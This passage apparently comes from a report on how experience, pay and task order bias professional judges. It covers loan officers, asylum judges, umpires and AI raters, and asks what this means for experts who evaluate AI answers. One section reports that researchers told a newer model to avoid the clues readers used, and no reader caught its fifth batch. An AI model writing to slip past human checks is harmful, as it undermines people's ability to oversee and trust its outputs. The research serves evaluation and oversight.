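One weakness of this design is that people who bet on three rounds at once also couldn't change their bets between rounds. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, avoided this by letting professional currency traders buy and sell whenever they liked for two weeks. The traders thought they were trying out a new trading platform. Those who saw prices every four hours invested 33% more in a risky fund and made 53% more profit than those who saw prices every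 second. The researchers had designed the fund to rise on average, so the extra profit is not a general estimate of what the bias costs. But the effect appeared even among people with many years of trading experience, in a setting much like their normal work.

Professionals from the Chicago exchange were more sensitive to losses in the betting experiment, but not in every task. In Alevy, Haigh and List's *Information Cascades* (2007), participants had to combine private clues with what they could infer from other people's earlier decisions. Students' behavior depended on whether they stood to gain or lose money, while the professionals' did not. The professionals were also better at judging how much evidence other people's decisions provided. From this experiment alone, a developer might have concluded that traders had overcome loss aversion, although the betting experiment alone might have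 suggested that trading made it worse.

### Bubbles

In a price bubble, an asset's price rises far above what the asset is worth. Real bubbles are hard to identify because nobody knows the asset's true value, but experimenters can set the income an asset will pay and so know exactly what it is worth. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, ran 116 experimental markets of this kind with 412 professionals and 502 students. They encouraged bubbles in some markets by giving participants a lot of cash at the start or adding more during trading. They discouraged them in others by keeping cash scarce or letting participants profit from falling prices.

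When conditions encouraged bubbles, a quarter of the main all-professional markets had them, and student markets had more and larger ones. When conditions discouraged bubbles, the professional markets had none, and students priced the asset about as accurately as professionals did. In this experiment, the market rules affected both groups in the same direction, and experience reduced the error. Professionals also improved pricing in mixed markets, where four professionals and four students together priced the asset about as accurately as professionals alone.

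In *Trading by Professional Traders* (Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues, 2020), traders and portfolio managers in the City of London produced no bubbles, a better result than in the larger study by Weitzel and colleagues. Cipriani and colleagues suggest the results differed because their participants traded for a living, while those in the larger study were financial professionals in general. That may be part of the reason, but Weitzel and colleagues also recruited from trading and fund management, and they set up some of their markets to provoke bubbles.

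In the London experiment, students did as well as traders on the Cognitive Reflection Test and slightly better on a standard intelligence test, so the traders' advantage can't come from banks hiring quicker thinkers. Cipriani and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning on the job, including learning how sophisticated other traders are. Banks may still select for traits that the tests didn't measure, so List's small experiment, with its near-random assignment, is more direct evidence of learning.

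### Habits that fit the job

*Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) draws on 13 studies that gave professionals and students the same laboratory tests of economic theory. The two groups responded similarly in nine of them. Where they differed, the students more often came closer to the theory's predictions.

People can depart from theory without making a mistake. Chief executives of coffee mills in Costa Rica, for example, sent more money to a stranger than students did in a game where a purely selfish player would send nothing. But generosity can't explain the results of an experiment in which nine experienced wool buyers and nine economics students took part in auctions of identical goods. The price dropped sharply during each session. Seven of the buyers didn't notice, and the students made much more money. At work, buyers have good reason to ignore price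 differences within a day, because real lots of wool differ in quality. The groups were tiny and the incentives unusual, but the buyers' own accounts support the explanation that they carried this habit into the laboratory.

A professional habit can look like a bias to outsiders. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which usually hurts performance. Guenther and Lordan (2023), in *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, found that 193 professional traders showed the effect in the direction that was profitable for them. If a price tends to return to its average, selling after a rise is sensible.

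Managers in the Chinese textile industry did better when an experiment resembled their work. They and a group of students played a game in which firms could hide their productivity from a central planner. The managers came closer to the theoretical solution when the options were called "easy" and "tough" contracts instead of having neutral labels. The change in labels made less difference to the students.

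Experience in a business doesn't always correct the errors that arise in it. One such error is the winner's curse: when several firms bid for a contract whose cost they can only estimate, the most optimistic firm tends to win, and so loses money. In the laboratory, construction executives with at least 20 years' experience made this mistake about as often as students did. Interviews later showed that their industry has arrangements that limit the damage, so the executives could run successful firms without having learned to avoid the mistake.

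The evidence from chess players is the most confusing. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and anyone who reasons backwards from the end will conclude that the first player should stop at once. In one experiment, every grandmaster who moved first against another chess player stopped at once, but in a very similar experiment none did. Fréchette could not reconcile the two results. He also warns that professionals who perform poorly have not always failed to transfer their skill, since some may never have lost the bias. Even the best golfers on the professional tour, for example, show loss aversion on the course.

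### Anchors in familiar work

Researchers have studied anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, in professionals doing ordinary parts of their jobs. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students in Tucson, Arizona, to visit a house and value it. Everyone received the same information except for the list price, which was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The higher list price raised the agents' average valuation by about $7,400 (41 cents per extra dollar of list price) and the students' by about $8,600 (48 cents). Most of the agents did not mention the list price among their main considerations.

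A list price can be real evidence of a house's value, because sellers usually know something about their house, but a dice roll is no evidence of how long a prison sentence should be. For *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll dice that were loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. The participants then said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and chose a sentence. Those who had rolled 3 gave about five months on average, and those who had rolled 9 gave about eight. Experience did not reduce the effect. The case was hypothetical, but the participants were familiar with sentencing and had seen that the number came from dice.

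Some professionals resist anchors better than novices. Weitzel and colleagues cite work by Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen, who found that financial professionals were less prone to anchoring than students. Together with the agents' slightly smaller shift, this suggests that knowing a subject can narrow the range of answers a person finds believable. That knowledge did not protect the lawyers, perhaps because several sentences can be reasonable for the same case and the dice could determine which one they chose.

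### When a specialist starts judging AI answers

Experience removes particular errors, mostly in the kind of task where people gained it, and even familiarity with the task doesn't guarantee that it will. List's card traders kept their advantage when the objects changed because they were still swapping one thing for another. A tax lawyer who starts grading AI answers knows the subject, but has probably never had to choose between two anonymous texts on a screen or score dozens of them in a row, so her expertise may not remove the biases that arise in those tasks.

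She should therefore be much better than a novice at catching errors of law, such as an allowance that doesn't exist or a deadline from the wrong year. Her legal work would not have taught her to stop favouring the answer on the left or the longer answer. She should also be prone to anchoring if she sees another rater's score, or the AI's own estimate, before forming a view. The lawyers in the dice experiment were influenced by a number they knew meant nothing, and a colleague's score looks far more relevant.

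Some of her professional habits may even hurt her performance, as the wool buyers' did. In a law firm, exact citations and confident drafting are reasonable signs that someone has done the research. A language model can produce both without any research behind them, so a specialist who relies on those signs could approve a wrong answer that a more suspicious outsider would check. She will also lack her profession's usual safeguards, such as a colleague's review or an opponent looking for mistakes. Like the construction executives, she may not know how much of her usual accuracy depends on them.

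Practice at evaluating AI could eventually correct these errors if the evaluator finds out which of her verdicts were wrong. The forced-trade experiment suggests that she won't find out by following her own inclinations. An evaluator tends to check answers that look doubtful and skip persuasive wrong ones, so someone else may have to choose which of her approvals she rechecks.

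## What happens when professionals judging cases are also paid to be accurate?

Raters usually judge unrelated outputs one after another, so the verdict on one shouldn't affect the next. Judges, baseball umpires and loan officers also decide cases in sequence. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that all three groups alternate too much. After saying yes, they are slightly less likely to say yes again, whatever the merits of the next case. This is a sequence effect, meaning that the cases judged just before a given case change the verdict on it. The loan officers were randomly assigned to pay schemes, so their results also show whether paying experienced professionals for accuracy reduces the bias.

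### Judges and umpires

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in the order they were filed. Overall, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. But some judges accept or refuse almost everyone from certain countries, which leaves them little room to alternate. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded those decisions and looked at consecutive cases heard on the same day, in which both applicants had come forward themselves or both were fighting removal. In these cases, judges were 3.3 points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. After two grants in a row, they were 5.5 points less likely to grant it than after two refusals.

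Nobody knows which of these decisions were wrong, but the researchers could estimate how many the sequence had changed. If b is the size of the sequence effect and a is the share of cases approved, then:

share of decisions reversed = 2 × b × a × (1 − a)

After a rejection, the approval rate is too high by a × b, and after an approval it is too low by (1 − a) × b. The formula weights each error by how often it occurs. For the judges with the 3.3-point effect, it gives 1.6% of decisions.

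With baseball umpires, the right answer is known because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch passed through a zone defined in the rules. Across almost 900,000 pitches, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, with location held fixed. The effect was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone, where the evidence was weakest, and 0.2 points for obvious pitches.

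### The loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment in Cole, Kanz and Klapper's *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2011). They recruited loan officers from Indian banks, typically with about ten years' experience, and obtained 676 small-business loan applications that a large lender had already processed. In each session, an officer approved or rejected six files in random order, seeing only what the lender had known when it first considered them. Most sessions contained four good loans and two that the researchers counted as bad, one that had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down.

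The researchers then paid each officer under one of three schemes, assigned at random for each session. Chen and colleagues call the first scheme "flat", but it paid 20 rupees for every approval and nothing for a rejection, which gave officers an incentive to approve loans. The other two based pay on how the approved loans had turned out. Average earnings were meant to be about one and a half times an officer's normal hourly wage.

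The table shows results for the 188 officers whose decisions Chen and colleagues analysed. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions under the same scheme. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Pay per approval | Pay for accuracy | Large reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a good loan | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 50 rupees |
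| Approving a bad loan | 20 rupees | 0 | −100 rupees |
| Rejecting any loan | 0 | 10 rupees | 0 |
| Good loans approved | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Bad loans approved | 72% | 61% | 55% |
| Correct verdicts | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Sequence effect, all officers (points) | −8.1 (−14 to −2) | −0.7 (−3 to +2) | +1.0 (−5 to +7) |
| Sequence effect, moderate officers (points) | −22.5 (−35 to −10) | −5.3 (−9 to −1) | −5.3 (−14 to +4) |

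Under pay per approval, a moderate officer was 22.5 percentage points less likely to approve a file after approving the previous one. If such an officer approves 70% of files, the formula 2 × 0.225 × 0.7 × 0.3 gives about 9% of decisions reversed, which matches the researchers' estimate. Some of those reversals corrected wrong verdicts. For an officer who is right 66% of the time, reversing 9% of decisions lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points.

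Both accuracy schemes cut the effect among moderate officers to about 5 points, which would still reverse 2% to 3% of their decisions. Only the estimate for the smaller bonus is clearly different from zero, but there are too few data on the larger bonus to show that it removed the bias. Raising the stakes did not reduce the effect further, which fits the pattern in Camerer and Hogarth's review. The evidence that the schemes differ at all is reasonable but not conclusive (p = 0.04 among moderate officers, 0.07 among all officers).

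The first pay scheme may also have distorted the comparison. Officers on it lost money whenever they rejected a file, but they knew their home banks might see their overall accuracy. Some may have rejected a few files for appearances and spaced them out, which would look like a sequence effect. AI raters on hourly pay don't have this financial reason to approve, so paying them for accuracy instead might produce a smaller improvement.

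### Better verdicts or just more rejections?

Officers paid for accuracy showed a smaller sequence effect, but they were not right more often. About two-thirds of the loans were good, so an officer who approved every file would have been right about 65% of the time, and pay per approval encouraged officers to approve more.

If a rejected bad loan counts as a hit, the approval rates in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.50 under pay per approval, 0.46 under pay for accuracy and 0.55 under the large reward and penalty. The threshold for rejecting (c) fell from 0.83 to 0.51 and then 0.40. Officers became readier to reject loans but hardly better at telling good ones from bad. The payment formulas encourage rejection. Under the second scheme, approving a loan pays more on average than rejecting it only if the loan has a better than 50% chance of being good. Under the third, the chance must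 exceed two-thirds.

Cole and colleagues had more data and adjusted for differences between officers and between files. Compared with the middle scheme, the large reward and penalty made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, while total approvals fell by less than 4 points. Officers therefore got better at telling good loans from bad ones, though there was no clear improvement on loans the lender had turned down. In sessions where officers had to pay to see more of a file, those facing the penalty also bought about one extra section.

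Pay affected the officers' risk ratings as well as their lending decisions. The officers knew that their ratings of each applicant's credit risk had no effect on their earnings, but when they were paid for approvals, they rated the same loans as safer. Perhaps they looked less hard for warning signs, or wanted their ratings to match decisions they already meant to make. Someone evaluating an AI model who has a reason to pass it might likewise give it better scores on the individual criteria.

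### Experience, education and time

Less experienced judges showed a larger sequence effect. Judges with less than eight years on the bench, the median, were 4.8 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant, compared with 1.6 points for longer-serving judges. Chen and colleagues also found that the effect shrank over individual judges' careers, so the departure of more biased judges can't explain the reduction. This is stronger evidence of learning than most comparisons between professionals and novices.

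Among loan officers, each doubling of experience was associated with a sequence effect about 1.6 percentage points smaller, although this result was only marginally significant. Officers with postgraduate degrees showed no detectable sequence effect. The time spent on a file mattered more. Estimates that pool the three pay schemes imply that officers who spent one minute on a file were about 13 percentage points less likely to approve it if they had approved the previous one, while those who spent four minutes were about 1 point less likely.

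The researchers didn't assign these characteristics at random, so officers who read slowly may simply be more careful people. Pay for accuracy lengthened the average review from 2.8 to 3.7 minutes, but by these estimates the extra time would account for only about 2 points of the improvement. The rest may have come from closer attention. On Camerer and Hogarth's account, added effort should help with this task because the officers already knew how to read a loan file.

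Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may show a smaller effect even if they expect a weak case after a strong one just as much as new judges do, because they learn more from the case itself and so rely less on that expectation. In Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, Shue said that reminding people that coin flips are unrelated has had limited success. Moskowitz thought that umpires would show less bias if someone graded them on every pitch.

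### Why people alternate

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. This is the belief that random outcomes soon balance out. Someone who holds it treats independent cases like balls drawn from a small urn without being put back. If the urn starts with four good balls and two bad ones, the second ball has a 60% chance of being good if the first was good, and an 80% chance if the first was bad. With a very large urn, the previous draw makes almost no difference.

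Most loan sessions held exactly four good files and two bad ones, so an officer who had worked this out would have been right to alternate. But the officers had no reason to expect this pattern, because the researchers had told them that the files came at random from a large pool. If officers had been using the pattern, those with the most to gain from accuracy should have alternated most, but they alternated least. The two accounts of the experiment disagree on one detail that might matter. Chen and colleagues write that officers knew that about two-thirds of the pool was good, while Cole and colleagues write that officers had no information about the ratio.

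Several other explanations predict alternation too:

- **Contrast.** An average case may look worse after an excellent one. If so, the quality of the previous case should matter even when the verdict on it is held fixed. In slides with the same title as the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) reported that it made no reliable difference for loan officers, and for judges the small effect ran the wrong way. They still don't rule contrast out, because their measures of quality may be poor and some versions of the gambler's fallacy make the same prediction.
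- **Quotas.** A judge may feel that only a certain number of applicants should succeed. In that case the number of recent grants should matter, but not their order. For judges, a refusal followed by a grant lowered the chance of another grant by 3.7 points compared with two refusals, while a grant followed by a refusal lowered it by only 0.8. Umpires also reacted most to the latest call. Loan officers did not, so this test doesn't exclude a private quota in their case, though they had no official one.
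- **A wish to look fair.** An umpire might make up for a harsh call with a kind one. But umpires alternated more after correct calls (1.8 points) than after mistaken ones (0.7 points), when they had more to make up for. The loan officers' decisions affected no borrower, and nobody reported the order of their verdicts to their banks. Judges may still worry about seeming too lenient.

It matters to developers whether the gambler's fallacy or contrast explains raters' behavior. If raters are reacting to the contrast with earlier answers, a run of excellent answers could lower the next score even if the raters have no expectations about how many answers should be good.

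### Sequence effects in rating AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs on a scale may make the opposite error. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) examined crowd workers' scores for machine translations on a 100-point slider. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 sentences, all in the same order. Workers' scores drifted towards the score they had just given, perhaps because they used it as an anchor. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations among reliable workers and by 0.19 among those who had failed the quality checks.

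The drift among reliable workers fell by about two-thirds between the first and last third of a batch, so a little practice helped. Adding workers helped less. A single worker's scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a well-rated translation than after a poorly rated one, and averaging 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order and erred in the same direction. Mathur and colleagues didn't expect this to change the ranking of translation systems much, since each system's outputs appeared at random points in the queue. They were more concerned about scores for single translations, which developers use to train automatic metrics.

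The same researchers found alternation when workers chose between two labels, for example whether or not one sentence followed from another. Those sentences weren't AI outputs, but the result matches the findings for judges and loan officers. Accept-or-reject decisions may therefore encourage alternation and sliding scales may encourage drift, although the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

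The order in which raters see items can also affect their judgments. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, had 908 people label batches of 50 tweets. By the end of a batch, annotators were 2.8 points less likely to call a tweet hateful and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive than at the start. They may have become tired or grown used to the language. If people screening a chatbot's outputs for abuse changed the same way, they would let more abuse through later in a shift.

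None of these studies tested experts rating AI outputs, which Mathur and colleagues left as an open question. Recent work on translation has mostly tried to avoid order effects instead of measuring them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shuffled the documents and let annotators go back and change earlier answers. *FiRE* (2026) tested whether the order of two translations affected which one language models preferred, but did not test its human annotators for this because they might remember a pair when they saw it again.

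The loan results suggest that fast raters are most at risk of bias. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators from a standard evaluation campaign took a median of 34 seconds per segment. Better-qualified annotators using nearly the same procedure took about two and a half minutes and marked five times as many errors. They may also have been less affected by the previous segment, but the study didn't test this.

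Paying such annotators for accuracy would be harder than paying the loan officers. Cole and colleagues had at least nine months of repayment history for each loan the bank had made, though they had to rely on the bank's earlier opinion of the applications it had turned down. For a legal memo or a research summary, the developer may have only another expert's opinion to compare with the annotator's. Waiting for better evidence can also weaken the incentive, as the loan officers put less effort into checking the files when they had to wait three months for their bonuses.

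## When does experience teach good judgement, and do AI evaluators get that experience?

Psychologists think long practice produces excellent judgement in some jobs and little more than confidence in others largely because jobs differ in how quickly and fully people learn the results of their decisions. A tennis player who tries a drop shot finds out within seconds whether it was a good idea. A loan officer may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done so.

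### Two conditions

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how quick judgements go wrong, including those of professionals. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose quick judgements were very good. He found that commanders of firefighting crews usually considered only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Other researchers in the same tradition studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though the nurses couldn't at first say how they knew.

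Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, where signs that people can learn to notice are reliably connected to what they are judging. The second is a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so a commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognise it. Public information about a company gives almost no sign of whether its shares will rise, because the price already reflects it, so even decades of picking shares teach an investor very little about which ones to pick.

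A regular environment can still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more often in the long run, and a player can learn which bets those are. Personal lending, by contrast, is on Kahneman and Klein's list of tasks where the signs are weak, which may partly explain why the Indian loan officers were so poor at telling good loans from bad ones.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Most of the second group have to predict human behaviour, which depends on many causes they can't see.

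Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at only some parts of their jobs. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professions have it. They warn that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily identify the limits of the professionals' skill.

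### Forecasters and clinicians

Calibration is one measure of whether people know how good their judgement is. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that weather forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses do nearly as well. In most studies of other people, those who say they are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time.

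A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being skilled. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Even real forecasters predict ordinary rain better than hail.

Clinical psychologists have a much worse record. Early studies found that they were no better than psychology students at diagnosis, and later reviews found at most a small advantage. In one study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He built a formula for each clinician to imitate their judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula weighs evidence the same way every time, so at least some of the clinicians' errors came from noise.

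Larrick and Feiler attribute the contrast to the feedback each group gets. A forecaster makes a prediction every day and knows by the next day whether it rained, while a clinician may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings with prompt, accurate feedback "kind" and settings with misleading feedback "wicked". One of his examples of a wicked setting involves an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected many of them himself. When they fell ill, their illness seemed to confirm his intuition.

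Accurate feedback can also mislead if it covers only some decisions. A manager sees how the people she hired turn out, but not the people she rejected. Feiler, Tong and Larrick studied a similar problem by asking people to estimate demand for a product from past sales. People could count the leftover stock when they ordered too much, but when they ordered too little they saw only that the product had sold out. They kept underestimating demand, even after training in the basic principles and with a financial incentive to be accurate.

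People can't use their own confidence to tell whether their judgement is right. Kahneman and Klein point out that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same, and that confidence depends more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality. In the Israeli army, Kahneman helped assess candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A language model's answer is usually internally consistent whether or not it is true, so evaluators have reason to distrust their confidence when they judge one.

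### What raters find out

Some mistakes in AI outputs are regular enough that evaluators can learn to spot them. Code that crashes and a figure copied wrongly from a table both leave signs that a careful person can find. But a false statement in a legal memo may look just like the true ones around it, so the evaluator has to check it against a source outside the memo.

The second condition is harder to meet. Raters usually submit a verdict and move on to the next item. The developer often hired them because it doesn't know the right answer either, so it can correct their mistakes only on any gold questions, which are items with known answers.

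Raters may instead learn how often they agree with their colleagues. This feedback can be quick and clear, but it teaches them to predict what other raters will say. If most of the team trusts confident prose, a rater who correctly marks it down will look unreliable and may learn to stop. Larrick and Feiler give the example of bloodletting, which doctors accepted for centuries while it harmed their patients. Researchers who study experts have a similar problem, because they often have to identify experts by asking others in the profession.

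New models make learning even harder. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who entered a skyscraper whose heat shielding had been damaged in a way they couldn't have expected. Their experience came from other buildings. Similarly, a rater who has spent a year learning one model's tendencies may look for the wrong signs in its successor.

People can learn without personal feedback. Medical students, for example, learn about diseases from what earlier doctors wrote down. A developer could likewise teach its raters about known errors, but most of the US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The order of cases affected the asylum judges less as their careers went on, even though nobody told them which decisions were wrong. But practice alone would not have shown them a mistake that they and their colleagues all made.

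### People who recognise AI writing

Some people become very good at one kind of judgement about AI outputs. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to decide whether articles were written by a person or a language model. The 300 articles came in five batches. Half were from American newspapers and magazines, and half were written by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so the freelancers couldn't tell them apart by topic. They earned $2 per article whatever they answered, or $15 to $30 an hour. They rated their confidence and explained every decision, but never learned which ones they had got wrong.

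Five people read the first 60 articles. Four rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then found four more people with similar experience, and they all did well too. The sensitivity figures in the table are calculated from each group's average rates.

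| First 60 articles | Four people who didn't use AI for writing | Five people who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.1 | about 3.3 |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The first group was almost as confident as the second, with almost no ability to justify it.

The five frequent users went on to read all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Individually, they got an average of about 28 wrong. The vote did much better because they noticed different things and so made different mistakes. They mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Some looked for words such as "testament" and "crucial", others for examples that always came in threes or quotations that all sounded alike. One noticed recurring names, and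 about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, included an Emily or a Sarah.

The less experienced readers also had theories, but their theories were wrong. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the people made more mistakes.

The frequent users got no feedback during the study, but they had probably had plenty before it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that AI wrote it, so every draft is a correctly labelled example of AI prose. This makes chatbot use a very kind setting for learning what AI prose looks like. Errors in the drafts aren't marked, however, so users are poorly placed to learn which statements are false. Russell and colleagues didn't test whether their readers could judge factual accuracy.

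A skill can also go out of date quickly, as it did for one of the five readers. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% in the fourth, which came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the fifth batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the readers had described, and this reader caught none. The reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Without feedback, the reader had no way to discover the mistake. The other four still did well, but if they had all relied on informality, the vote would have failed too.

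This study is small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign experience with AI. People who edit for a living may have been attentive readers before chatbots existed. The models are also old. The result conflicts with *Beyond pass or fail*, which found that heavy chatbot users were no better at telling AI responses from human ones. The kind of use may matter, since asking a chatbot for recipes or directions gives people little reason to study its prose.

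### Specialists near chance

People with deep knowledge of a subject often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI content from human work. The table shows results for some of the professional groups.

| Group | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
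| University lecturers | 63 | Academic writing | Right on 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
| Mental health clinicians | 45 | Advice to newspaper readers | Could not tell them apart |
| Security professionals | 21 | Phishing content | 57% right |
| Oral and facial surgeons | 20 | Research manuscripts in their field | 54% right |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% right |
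| Physical therapy admissions raters | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |
| Expert poets | 2 | Poetry | Both right |

The two groups that did very well had only two members each, so their results could easily be due to unusual members or an easy test. In several studies of manuscripts and personal statements, the evaluators often thought that the AI versions were better and that humans had written them.

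Ramos searched a single database and didn't pool the results, because the studies were too different. The review's margins of error are based on the number of people and ignore how many texts each person judged. By that method, a group of eight would have to be right about 85% of the time to count as better than chance. Some of the groups may therefore have had a little more ability than the review suggests. Even so, 54% or 57% is far below the 91% that the frequent users averaged individually.

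The two sets of results suggest that subject knowledge and practice with AI outputs are separate skills. A surgeon can spend twenty years reading manuscripts without ever seeing one labelled as AI-written, while a freelance editor may see several a day. The comparison is imperfect because the texts and models differed between studies. In one study that Ramos reviewed, experience with AI tools made no significant difference to how well 104 adults recognised AI images. A better test would compare surgeons who edit AI drafts every day with surgeons who don't.

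The surgeons can fail to recognise AI writing and still be useful evaluators, because they could notice a dangerous dose that the editor would miss. But a developer that hires them for their medical knowledge shouldn't assume they also know how AI text tends to mislead.

### Experience with only half the comparison

Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial to test whether software developers who use AI every day can judge how much it helps them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task, and paid them $150 an hour.

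Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Their estimates were far off even at the lower end of that interval.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. A developer finds out how long every task takes, which is good practice for predicting the next one. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so each finished task supplies only half of the comparison. The developers recorded their own hours, but to see the effect of AI they would have had to compare averages across many different tasks. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken that for saving time.

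Subject expertise and payment didn't make predictions accurate either. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The economics experts expected AI to cut the time by 39% and the machine learning experts expected 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though neither result clearly differed from zero. Many developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity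 experiment* and estimated a gain of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This suggests that the developers' expectations had some predictive value.

Newer models help more. In the pilot experiment for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the company's older Opus 4.6.

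People's estimates of their own gains from AI remain hard to check. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed very large gains in value. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

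METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR thinks this may be because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed, although they may also have overcorrected or had work that AI helped less. If the first explanation is right, people can adjust for an error that someone has measured in their peers, even when their own work never reveals it.

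## Which biases remain when experts compare and grade AI answers?

One way to measure a bias is to vary a single feature of an answer, such as its length, and see how much the verdicts change. Wu and Aji (2023) did this for several features in *Style Over Substance*, comparing the verdicts of two groups of people with those of two language models.

Wu and Aji had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, while others had planted mistakes of fact, spelling or grammar. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The factual mistakes ranged from an invented name to advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Judges saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. A group of 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 graduates with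 at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country made 200. Wu and Aji call these graduates experts, but they weren't specialists in the questions' subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two versions have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win this share of the time, with a tie counting as half a win:

P(version 1 wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)]

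An answer with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The table shows how many points a correct 100-word answer lost after each change.

| Change to the answer | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
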